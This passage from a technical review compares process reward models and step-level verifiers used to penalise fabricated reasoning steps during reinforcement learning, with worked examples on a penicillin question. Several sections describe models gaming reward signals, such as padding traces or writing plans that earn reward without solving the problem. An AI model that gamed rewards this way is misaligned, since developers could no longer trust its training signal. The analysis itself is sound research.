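| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the smallest dataset. For choosing among answers, however, the new Monte Carlo labels came first and the human labels came third. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any of these PRMs, at 66.2%. But the reversal makes sense if Monte Carlo labels train a PRM to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. A PRM that marks down a right answer because of a false step scores lower when the test checks only the answer.

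Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the PRMs released by other groups often behaved like outcome reward models. In more than 40% of cases, these PRMs gave their lowest score in a solution to the final step, which usually contains the answer.

The type of label also affects how to combine step scores. Multiplying them is reasonable if each is the probability that a step is correct. But each Monte Carlo score is a new estimate of the chance that the whole solution will succeed. A sound solution to a hard problem might score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as it progresses. The product is 0.16, but the best estimate for the whole solution is the last score, 0.9. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, using the last score worked better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while products and minimums worked better with human or model-judge labels.

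They then combined the two automatic methods through consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo estimate put the first error in the same place. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The PRMs they released were trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way, and scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

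Consensus filtering tends to remove correctly labelled examples of harmless false steps, which matter for fabrication because an outcome reward misses them. The judge may mark such a step as an error, but the Monte Carlo method will find no error because some continuations still succeed. The two disagree, so the filter discards the solution.

The resulting PRMs nevertheless recognised many such steps. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. In Zhang and colleagues' results, pooled over all 521, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in about 4% of cases, one trained on PRM800K in 33%, and the two released PRMs in 56% and 66%. In mathematics, a verifier can evidently learn from harmful errors to recognise many harmless ones. But recognising an invented hospital takes knowledge of where Fleming worked, which practice at spotting bad algebra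 doesn't supply.

Other researchers have changed how often the judge runs or what it sees. In *ScalePRM*, a model verifies each step several times without using the right answer, and the combined verdicts become the label. A PRM trained on these labels reached 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 66.4 from labels made with access to the right answers. Repetition removes random mistakes, but not mistakes the model makes every time. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), the judge, Gemini-3-Pro, sees the right answer while it labels the steps. That can help it catch a wrong step, but it could also make it too lenient towards any step that leads to the right answer.

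Rizvi and colleagues gave the judge model a full worked solution to each problem. For each step, the judge identified the relevant lines of the question, the worked solution and the rest of the trace, then explained its verdict and labelled the step right or wrong. The judge needed only one pass, so the method used less than half as many tokens as Monte Carlo labelling on MATH. Its accuracy was almost the same (76.2% against 76.4%), but it accepted more of the correct steps and more of the wrong ones. The method needs a reliable worked solution for every problem, and fabrication is often hardest to catch on problems that don't have one.

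### Programs and fixed rules

A program can replace the judge when the property to check has an exact definition. Given the line "17 × 24 = 408", it can do the multiplication and compare its answer with 408. The verdict doesn't depend on how confidently the line is worded, and running the check again gives the same result. The difficulty is translating ordinary prose into something the program can read.

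In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the developers first fine-tune the model on synthetic traces with a predictable structure, so that a verifier can extract individual claims from each new trace and compare them with known facts about the problem. The reward combines these results with a score for the final answer. Checking each claim this way comes close to measuring truth, but it only works in domains where the developers already have the relevant facts.

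*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* uses formal tools to label the steps of solutions to logic and theorem-proving tasks, then trains a PRM on those labels. The labels are accurate for the formal tasks. When the PRM grades reasoning in ordinary language, however, its scores are predictions, like any other PRM's, and the formal check doesn't guarantee them.

The verifier in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) checks the intermediate products of an agent's work, not its reasoning text. It uses only the inputs specified for each check and returns a score between 0 and 1. If it returns nothing, the process reward is zero. Because the verifier ignores the reasoning text, it doesn't have to interpret sentences such as "this looks promising", but it also doesn't penalize a false statement there as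 long as the product passes.

Fixed rules state explicitly what counts as a good step, which also makes it possible to see what they miss. For example, an arithmetic checker would accept "17 × 24 = 408" in a problem that called for division, because it checks only the calculation.

### Verifiers that write out their own check

The PRMs in the earlier comparison read a step and produce a number. A generative verifier writes an analysis first, so it can redo a calculation before reaching a verdict. GenPRM, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues developed, also writes a short Python program for each step, runs it and reads the output. Its score is the probability it then assigns to the word "Yes". Running the check several times and averaging the scores gives a more reliable verdict but uses more compute.

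To create training data, the developers had another model, QwQ-32B, write analyses and programs for solutions to MATH problems. They compared the relative-progress labels with a model judge's labels and discarded a solution if the two disagreed on any step. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 examples. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 with eight.

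Most of the gain came from the written analysis. With eight checks, a verifier trained only on analyses scored 78.8, while one trained only on programs scored 69.6. A verifier trained on the same data without analyses or programs scored 60.0. With the fully trained verifier, adding programs and their output to the analysis raised the score from 79.3 to 80.5. Code can confirm arithmetic, but it is of limited use for factual questions such as where Fleming had his laboratory.

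ThinkPRM and R-PRM, two other verifiers in this family, also learn from written checks. According to Rizvi and colleagues, a more capable model writes the checks, and the developers keep only those whose step labels match the human labels in PRM800K. The verifiers therefore still learn the standard of correctness that the human labellers followed.

A verifier's written check can sound convincing and still be wrong. Verifiers also perform better on some kinds of steps than others. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges of scientific reasoning on four benchmarks. GPT-5-Mini came close to their specialised verifier on ordinary steps but did much worse on steps that called a tool, a weakness that an average over both kinds would hide.

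### Checking facts against a text

Verifiers usually check whether a text supports a factual claim, as a substitute for checking whether the claim is true. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the claim. An entailment model predicts whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Li and Ng's sentence scores of 1, −1 and 0 correspond to these verdicts.

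A claim can be true and still get a neutral verdict. For example, "Fleming received the Nobel Prize in 1945" is true, but it gets a neutral verdict if the passage never mentions the Nobel Prize.

Entailment models are less reliable when the claim is a step in an argument. Math-Shepherd tested an earlier method that accepted a mathematical step if it had an entailment relation with any single step in a reference solution. The method was 61.3% accurate with a small model and 75.6% with a 13-billion-parameter one, while Monte Carlo labelling reached 85.0% with the larger model. The entailment method probably did worse partly because a correct step may combine several lines of the reference. Rizvi and colleagues found that about a fifth of the steps they labelled needed more than one line to judge.

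Sentences also bundle claims together. "Fleming, a Scottish bacteriologist, discovered penicillin in 1928 at a hospital in Edinburgh" contains at least five:

- Fleming was Scottish.
- He was a bacteriologist.
- He discovered penicillin.
- He made the discovery in 1928.
- He made it at a hospital in Edinburgh.

A verifier can isolate any mistake in a sentence by splitting it into atomic facts, which are claims too small to be partly true. A search system can then retrieve passages for each claim, and an entailment model compares the claim with those passages. The same method can grade a finished long answer.

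Splitting a step into separate claims creates more opportunities for error. If the verifier is right 90% of the time on each claim and its errors are independent, it judges every claim in a five-claim step correctly only 59% of the time. Checking claims separately can also miss a bad inference. "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, so he must have received the prize in 1928" contains a true claim about the discovery and a false one about the prize, but the mistake is inferring the second from the first. Separate checks would reject this step because the claim about the prize is false, but they would pass the same bad inference if its conclusion happened to be true.

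In question answering with retrieved documents, a verifier needs to check whether each step is logically valid and whether the retrieved passages support it. The process reward model in *PRO-Step* (2026) checks both. If both verdicts are accurate, it catches faulty conclusions drawn from supported premises as well as valid conclusions drawn from unsupported ones. A step can still pass both checks and be false if the passages themselves are wrong.

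### Suppositions, corrections and missing evidence

Some sentences in a trace are suppositions rather than factual claims. The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational begins by supposing that it equals a fraction $a/b$ in lowest terms. The supposition is false, and the proof works by showing that it leads to a contradiction. A verifier that treats every sentence as a factual claim would penalize the opening line and several of the lines that follow from it. It should check the conditional claim, "if $\sqrt{2} = a/b$, then $a^2 = 2b^2$", and keep track of where the supposition ends. Otherwise, something derived from the false supposition could later be stated as an established fact.

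Li and Ng's neutral score suits "Wait" on its own, but the sentences around it are harder to score, as in "He received the prize in 1928. Wait, that was the discovery. The prize was in 1945." A verifier that grades sentences separately would penalise the false first sentence, even though a later sentence corrects it. Monte Carlo scoring might give the first sentence a high score because continuations often correct the date. Which is better depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants a reliable final trace might ignore a corrected error, while one who wants the model to stop inventing dates would probably penalise it.

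The standard datasets offer little help with judging corrections, which are common in the traces of current reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labelled incorrect, so their data, like PRM800K, contains few labelled corrections.

A sentence may also depend on earlier ones for its meaning. A verifier can't check "He received it in 1945" until a person or program rewrites it as "Alexander Fleming received the Nobel Prize in 1945". That rewriting can introduce a mistake. If the trace also mentions Robert Koch, the rewrite might name him instead, and the verifier would then check a claim that isn't in the trace.

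The last difficult case is a true claim that the evidence doesn't mention. A neutral verdict means only that the verifier found no support. The claim may be invented, the search may have failed, or the passage may cover something else. Scoring the claim as 0 leaves some fabrications unpunished, but scoring it as −1 punishes true background knowledge and pushes the model to repeat the supplied text. The stricter rule may make sense for a contract summary, but it usually doesn't for an open question about history.

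### Errors that become visible later

A false step can look reasonable until a later step relies on it. Suppose a model is answering a question about the Louvre and writes "Paris is a city in Texas". This is true of Paris, Texas, so it may pass a check against an encyclopedia. Two lines later, the model concludes that the Louvre is in Texas. A verifier that checks the steps in order may reject only this conclusion, although the model made its mistake earlier, when it picked the wrong Paris.

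In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) check each step in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the problem and the earlier steps support the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step provides a valid basis for the next one. A step that fails the incoming check is immediately suspect. A step that passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one marks a stretch of the trace that needs a closer look.

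Their method splits that stretch into smaller units and checks it again. If the problem remains, a language model proposes the steps most likely to have caused it, and the method compares them. Wang and colleagues also prove that no method using only the incoming checks can always find the earliest point where either check exposes a problem, because two traces can have identical incoming results and differ only in the outgoing ones. The proof concerns where an error becomes detectable, so it doesn't guarantee that the last stage will find the true cause.

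*GPRM* (2026) also uses a verifier that looks ahead, reading its own earlier judgments, the current step and the steps that follow. This is practical for grading a complete rollout, but not for choosing the next step while the model is still writing, because the later steps don't exist yet.

### How accurate are current verifiers?

The score on ProcessBench combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier locates the first error exactly. The other is the share of sound solutions in which it correctly finds no error. If these are $a$ and $b$, the score is their harmonic mean:

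$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. On the MATH part of the benchmark, one of Rizvi and colleagues' verifiers approved nearly everything, passing 91.6% of sound solutions but locating the error in only 6.1% of flawed ones, for a score of 11.4.

The following scores are averages over the benchmark's four parts, which range from grade-school to olympiad problems.

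| Verifier | Method | F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General model with a grading prompt | 61.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ScalePRM | PRM trained on repeated model checks | 67.5 | *ScalePRM* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM trained after consensus filtering | 78.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GenPRM-32B | Written analysis and code, eight checks | 82.6 | *GenPRM* |
| QwQ-32B | General reasoning model with a grading prompt | 83.7 | *GenPRM* |
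| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Judge trained to predict outcomes | 85.2 | Fan and colleagues |
| o1-mini | General reasoning model with a grading prompt | 87.9 | Zhang and colleagues |

All these scores except Fan and colleagues' September 2026 result come from models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show the limit of what current models can do. *GPRM* claims state-of-the-art results on benchmarks of this kind. General reasoning models match or beat most of the specialised verifiers here, including GenPRM, which learned from analyses that QwQ-32B wrote.

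The averages combine problems of very different difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 87.3 on grade-school problems but 71.1 on the hardest part, Omni-MATH. There it failed to locate the first error in about 35% of flawed solutions and reported an error in about 21% of sound ones. All four parts contain only mathematics, so even a very high score is little evidence that a verifier can recognise a made-up date, quotation or source.

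### Why most flagged steps can be true

An accurate verifier can still be wrong about most of the steps it flags if false steps are rare. If 5 of 100 steps are false, and the verifier correctly judges 90% of false steps and 90% of true ones, it flags on average 4.5 of the 5 false steps and 9.5 of the 95 true ones. Only 4.5 of the 14 flagged steps, or 32%, are false.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of steps that are false, $s$ the share of false steps that the verifier flags, and $t$ the share of true steps that it passes. Then

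$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

Reducing false alarms improves this figure most. If the verifier in the example caught every false step but still flagged 10% of true ones, the share of flagged steps that are false would rise only from 32% to 34%. If it still caught 90% of false steps but flagged only 1% of true ones, the share would rise to 83%.

Good mathematical verifiers probably do better than the 90% example. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed 88.2% of the sound solutions in the MATH part of ProcessBench. If those solutions had ten steps each and false alarms were independent, it would have passed about 98.7% of true steps. It also located the first error in 74.2% of flawed solutions. If we use 98.7% and 74.2% as rough values for $t$ and $s$, and 5% of steps are false, about three quarters of its flags would be correct.

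If training makes false steps rarer and the verifier stays the same, a growing share of its penalties will fall on true steps. With the original 90% verifier, 69% of flagged steps are false when 20% of all steps are false, but only 8% are false when 1% of all steps are.

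## How do step scores become a training signal?

A verifier gives one score per step, but GRPO needs one advantage per token. Developers must decide how to combine the scores in a trace and which tokens get credit. Both decisions affect what the model learns, even if every score is accurate.

### Combining the scores of a trace

Suppose a verifier scores four steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the model then adds three more steps that score 0.9 each.

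| Rule | Four steps | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.90 | 5.60 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Summing or averaging step scores lets the model offset a bad step by adding good ones. Multiplying them gives longer traces lower scores, even when they contain no mistakes. Taking the minimum doesn't reward padding, but a trace with five false steps can score the same as a trace with one. Using only the last step's score leaves out any earlier bad step, which is acceptable only when the scores estimate success, as Monte Carlo scores do.

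Some developers use the product or the minimum of the step scores as the only reward for a rollout. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) object in *VeriGate* that one biased step score distorts the reward for the entire response, and that the model no longer learns which step was at fault.

The product does have a clear meaning if each score is a conditional probability. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step $t$ given that it was sound until then. The probability that all $T$ steps are sound is the product of the terms $1-h(t)$, and its logarithm is a sum, which gives each step its own reward:

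$$r_t = \log(1-h(t)), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h(t))$$

A step that is 95% likely to be sound gets a reward of about −0.05, and one that is 10% likely gets −2.3. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding a trace with extra steps can't raise its reward. However, a step counts as an error only if the trace can no longer reach the right answer after it, so a fabrication that leaves the right answer reachable does not count as one.

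### Choosing which tokens get the credit

The simplest method gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as GRPO does with an outcome reward. A method can instead base the advantage of each step's tokens on that step's own score, which targets a false sentence directly. It can also pass credit backwards, so that a step's advantage depends on the scores of the steps after it. This makes sense when an early step causes a later failure, but it also penalises true statements that came before an unrelated false one.

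In its mathematics setting, *BoT-GRPO* (2026) gives a step score of zero to every step after the first incorrect one. Steps that build on a mistake therefore earn no step credit, but a later step that corrects the mistake also earns none.

### One reward for the whole rollout

KnowRL, a method for reducing fabrication in factual question answering, checks individual facts but gives all tokens in a rollout the same advantage. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, use GPT-4o-mini to split the trace into $M$ atomic facts and check each one against passages from a knowledge base. A fact scores $v_j = 1$ if the passages support it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is

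$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j$$

The format term is +1 if the output uses the required tags and −1 if it doesn't. The answer term is +2 for a right answer, +1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A trace with no facts gets 0 for the last term.

Because KnowRL rewards refusals, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is likely enough to be right. With an ordinary outcome reward, a refusal earns nothing, so any chance of being right makes guessing better. Under KnowRL, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected answer reward of $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$, which exceeds the +1 for refusing only if $p$ is above two thirds. This assumes that the share of supported facts is the same whether the model guesses or refuses.

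The answer affects the reward more than the facts do, because a right answer is worth 3 points more than a wrong one, while the factual term adds at most 1 point. Suppose that in the four penicillin rollouts, the passages support two of A's three facts, both of B's, two of C's three and none of D's. If all four rollouts have a valid format, A's advantage is about +0.89, compared with +1 under the outcome reward. The invented Edinburgh hospital lowers A's reward, but the sentence containing it still gets a positive advantage.

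### Flipping the sign on individual sentences

Li and Ng address this problem with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization, or FSPO. It adds the mean of the sentence scores to the answer reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $N$ sentences $z_1, \dots, z_N$, each scored +1, 0 or −1, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

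GRPO turns the totals into one advantage $A_i$ per rollout. FSPO then adjusts it for the tokens in each sentence:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} -A_i & \text{if } A_i \text{ and } R_{\text{fact}}(z_j) \text{ have opposite signs} \\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A contradicted sentence in an above-average rollout becomes less likely, and a supported sentence in a below-average rollout becomes more likely.

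To continue the penicillin example, suppose the evidence says that Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928 and received the prize in 1945, and doesn't mention Koch. Each trace has three sentences:

- **A:** "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin." "He made the discovery at a hospital in Edinburgh." "He received the Nobel Prize in 1945."
- **B:** "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin." "He received the Nobel Prize in 1945." "That answers the question."
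- **C:** "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin." "He made the discovery in 1928." "He received the Nobel Prize in 1928."
- **D:** "Robert Koch discovered penicillin." "Koch received the Nobel Prize in 1905." "So the discoverer of penicillin received it in 1905."

| Rollout | Sentence scores | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage for each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, −1, +1 | 1.33 | +0.73 | +0.73, **−0.73**, +0.73 |
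| B | +1, +1, 0 | 1.67 | +1.10 | +1.10, +1.10, +1.10 |
| C | +1, +1, −1 | 0.33 | −0.37 | +0.37, +0.37, −0.37 |
| D | −1, 0, −1 | −0.67 | −1.46 | −1.46, −1.46, −1.46 |

The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.91, so A's advantage is $(1.33-0.67)/0.91 = +0.73$. The flip changes this to −0.73 for the Edinburgh sentence, so training makes the sentence less likely. Without the flip, its advantage would stay at +0.73. B and C open with the same sentence as A, and their advantages average +0.37, so the invented hospital would gain even relative to those alternatives. Li and Ng trained a version without the flip as a comparison.

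FSPO also corrects the treatment of C. The sentence naming Fleming, which got −1 under the outcome reward, now gets +0.37.

The rule handles unmentioned facts less well. Koch did win in 1905, but the evidence doesn't mention him, so that sentence scores 0 and keeps D's full penalty of −1.46. FSPO penalises a fabrication in an above-average rollout only if the evidence contradicts it. If the evidence didn't cover where Fleming worked, the fabricated Edinburgh sentence would score 0, A would tie with B, and the sentence would get +0.93.

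A supported sentence can also get more credit in a very bad rollout than in a good one, because the rollout determines the size of the adjustment. If the evidence did mention Koch's prize, that sentence would score +1 and end up with +1.36. No sentence in B, the best rollout, would get more than +1.15.

### When every rollout scores the same

Li and Ng claim that this rule keeps the gradient "strictly non-zero" whenever the evidence supports or contradicts at least one sentence. They say this lets a model escape the state described in their third theorem, in which it always gives the same wrong answer.

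Their formula doesn't support that claim. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong, and each has one supported, one contradicted and one neutral sentence. Every total is 0, so every advantage is 0, with or without the sign flip. The advantages are also 0 if the model always writes the same wrong output, because identical rollouts get the same total. In both cases, the step scores contribute nothing to the update.

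FSPO makes ties less common because wrong rollouts with different mean factuality scores get different rewards, so the model can learn from them. But dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the difference was. If one rollout in four scores higher than the other three, which tie, its advantage is +1.73 and theirs are −0.58, whether the gap is 0.3 or 0.01. In a group where all the answers are wrong, a small verifier error can therefore determine the whole update.

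### Grading steps only when the answer is right

FSPO gives credit to supported sentences even if they lead to a wrong answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, use a stricter rule in their method, FaithRL. They designed it for small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied text. If the answer is wrong, every token in the trace gets −1. If the answer is right, a verifier grades each sentence:

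$$R_{\text{sentence}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the sentence is unfaithful} \\ \max(0,\,1-R_{\text{inf}})-R_{\text{rep}} & \text{if the sentence is faithful}\end{cases}$$

The tokens of the final answer always get +1 or −1 for the answer itself. Two penalties, $R_{\text{inf}}$ and $R_{\text{rep}}$, discourage traces that repeat safe statements. $R_{\text{inf}}$ applies when a faithful sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and it grows by 0.2 with each further near-copy of the same sentence. $R_{\text{rep}}$ applies to the whole trace if too many of its short word sequences are repeats. The lowest possible reward is −1.

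In the penicillin example, the three sentences in A get +1, −1 and +1 before any penalties. Everything in C gets −1, including the true statement that Fleming discovered penicillin. This avoids rewarding true statements that don't lead to the right answer, but it punishes true steps in failed attempts, as the outcome reward does. FaithRL has no neutral score either, so a harmless sentence such as "That answers the question" gets −1 unless the verifier judges it faithful.

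Nie and colleagues say that FSPO averages scores over the trace and fails to penalise unfaithful steps. This is true of FSPO's total reward but overlooks its sign flip. Their method and FSPO use the same verifier, HHEM-2.1, so they differ mainly in how they turn its scores into credit.

A right answer can also serve as the condition for one grade covering the whole trace. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply this to programming. Their reward model scores a trace between 0 and 1 for its overall reasoning quality, including factual accuracy and logical rigour. To train it, they had another model write improved and deliberately flawed versions of reasoning traces, and taught the reward model to prefer the better version in each pair. The reward for training the programming model is

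$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{answer}}=1]\cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 only if the program passes every test. A well-written trace earns nothing extra if the program fails.

The reasoning score also lets the model learn from groups where every answer is right and an ordinary outcome reward has no effect. If all four penicillin rollouts had answered 1945, a lower reasoning score for A would give it a negative advantage and the others a positive one. But the negative advantage would apply to every token in A, so its true sentences would also become less likely.

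### Regenerating from the last faithful sentence

FaithRL also changes which rollouts the model learns from. When the verifier finds an unfaithful sentence, FaithRL cuts the trace before it, adds the preceding sentences to the prompt, and has the model continue from there. In rollout A, the model would keep "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin" and write a new continuation to replace the Edinburgh sentence.

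The method starts with half as many rollouts as standard GRPO and generates one more for each, so the total is the same. If a trace contains an unfaithful sentence, the extra rollout is a regenerated continuation of that trace. Otherwise, it is a complete new rollout from the original prompt.

The original and regenerated rollouts share an opening, so the difference between their rewards, $R$ and $R'$, depends on what follows it. The shared opening effectively gets the average, $(R+R')/2$. Relative to this average, the new continuation gets $(R'-R)/2$ and the old one gets $(R-R')/2$. For example, if $R=0.4$ and $R'=1$, the opening gets 0.7, the new continuation gets $+0.3$, and the old one gets $-0.3$.

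Nie and colleagues call this an implicit step-level reward, but it can't replace the sentence grades. Suppose the model replaces the Edinburgh sentence with a true one and again answers 1945. If the reward depended only on the answer, $R$ and $R'$ would be equal, so the comparison wouldn't discourage the invention. If the new continuation reached a wrong answer, the comparison would favour the original, which contains the invented hospital. Nie and colleagues say the regenerated rollout usually scores higher, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

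### Letting the worst step set the value

Reinforcement learning usually values a step by adding up the rewards that follow it, often with less weight on distant ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main reason models learn to exploit process reward models. When developers use process reward models to choose among solutions, they often rank the solutions by their lowest step score, but reinforcement learning usually adds up the same scores. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too.

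If step $w$ has the lowest score in a trace of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The worst step and every step before it get the lowest score, because the earlier steps led to the failure. Later steps get nothing, because they can't change the lowest score.

To implement this without rewriting the training algorithm, the developers transform each score before adding the scores up as usual:

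$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Lower scores get more weight, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the lowest score has any weight. The following table uses a nine-step solution from their paper, in which the process reward model gave negative scores to steps it classified as wrong. The last column uses $T=1$. The values omit the baseline that training would subtract.

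| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the exact minimum | Credit from PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
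| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

The first three steps only describe what the model is going to do. Summing the scores rewards these steps strongly and penalises the rest, so a model could earn reward by planning without solving the problem. PURE discourages all nine steps, most strongly step 5, the first mistake.

PURE assigns credit less precisely than FSPO when a fabrication is isolated. If we apply the exact minimum to the sentence scores in rollout A, the Edinburgh sentence and the true sentence before it both get −1, and the final sentence gets 0. Penalizing the earlier sentence makes sense if it led the model towards the mistake, which is more likely in a derivation than in a list of facts.

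### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) also proposes rewarding a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a right answer. A step that raises the chance from 30% to 60% earns +0.3, and one that lowers it from 60% to 50% earns −0.1. Sampling continuations for every step takes a lot of compute, so the paper uses a trained verifier to predict the change.

They measure the change by having a separate model, called the prover, complete the solutions. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) helps explain why the choice of model matters. If the model in training completes its own solutions, the change in its success probability is exactly the step's advantage under an outcome reward. The paper also shows that GRPO's update points on average in the direction that raises the success rate, even though GRPO gives every step in a solution the same credit. Measuring progress with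 the model in training can therefore make the credit less noisy, but it doesn't change the training objective.

Using a different prover can change the credit a step receives. Suppose the model in training ignores a false step, so its chance of success doesn't change, but a weaker prover relies on the step and fails. Progress measured with that prover would be negative. A prover that always succeeds or always fails would give every step a score of zero, so the prover can't be too strong or too weak.

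Like GenPRM's relative scores, this reward does not penalize the invented hospital, at least when the prover can name the year without knowing where Fleming worked.

### Deriving step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME produces step-level rewards without step labels. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME trains its process reward model during reinforcement learning, using only whether the answers are right.

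The method builds on an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The verifier is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and its score for a token depends on how much more likely it considers the token than a reference model does:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The constant $\beta$ scales the token scores. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the verifier assigns a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the token scores about +0.07. The response's score is the sum of its token scores, and training raises this sum for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The token scores can then serve as rewards. For each token, PRIME adds the rewards from that token onwards to the outcome reward and subtracts a baseline calculated from the other rollouts.

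These rewards are more detailed than the labels they are learned from, which don't identify false steps. If an invented detail is equally common in right and wrong answers, the labels don't train the verifier to penalise it. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also tried adding data with step labels and found no further improvement. But it tested how well the verifier selected right answers to mathematics problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether step labels help it find false steps that lead to right answers.

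PRIME also needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this by comparing two attempts at the same task. It trains the verifier to give the better attempt a higher total score and uses the same kind of log-ratio to score each action.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate uses step scores from a process reward model only when every answer in a group is wrong, because the outcome reward then gives the model nothing to learn from. It applies ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and it leaves the step scores out when all the answers are right.

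Such groups are common on hard problems. Before training, Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got no reward on 41.7% of the problems in MATH and 79.2% of those in DAPO-MATH, another mathematics dataset. After one pass through the training data with GRPO, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

When VeriGate does use the process reward model, each step is credited with its own score and the scores of all the steps after it. For step $j$ of rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps,

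$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

where $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. The sum gives credit to a doubtful-looking step if it leads to good ones.

Summing the scores from each step onward also favours early steps. Suppose every rollout has five steps and every step scores 0.8. The sums are 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, and normalising them gives advantages of +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. Training therefore encourages the first two steps and discourages the last two, even though all five are equally good. When scores are positive, longer traces also accumulate larger sums.

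Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every $c_{i,j}$, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. They argue that this makes the method harder to exploit. But the result doesn't cover adding the same amount to every step score, which could happen if the process reward model overrates a writing style. An extra 0.1 per step adds 0.5 to the first sum in a five-step trace but 0.1 to the last.

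VeriGate never grades a trace that reached the right answer. Because the four penicillin rollouts include both right and wrong answers, VeriGate would treat them exactly as GRPO does and give the Edinburgh sentence +1.

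## What did experiments in mathematics find?

In mathematics, step-level supervision has worked better for choosing among finished solutions than for training the model that writes them. Most experiments measured only how often the final answer was right, so they are weak evidence about false steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In the main exception, which was also one of the earliest experiments, Uesato and colleagues (2022) had people check the reasoning behind right answers for mistakes.

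### Grade-school problems, with people checking the steps

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. Some versions of the model were first trained to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. Others were given five worked examples in the prompt and then trained only on their own attempts. Most versions also went through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the final answer was correct, an outcome reward model's (ORM's) score, or a process reward model's (PRM's) scores.

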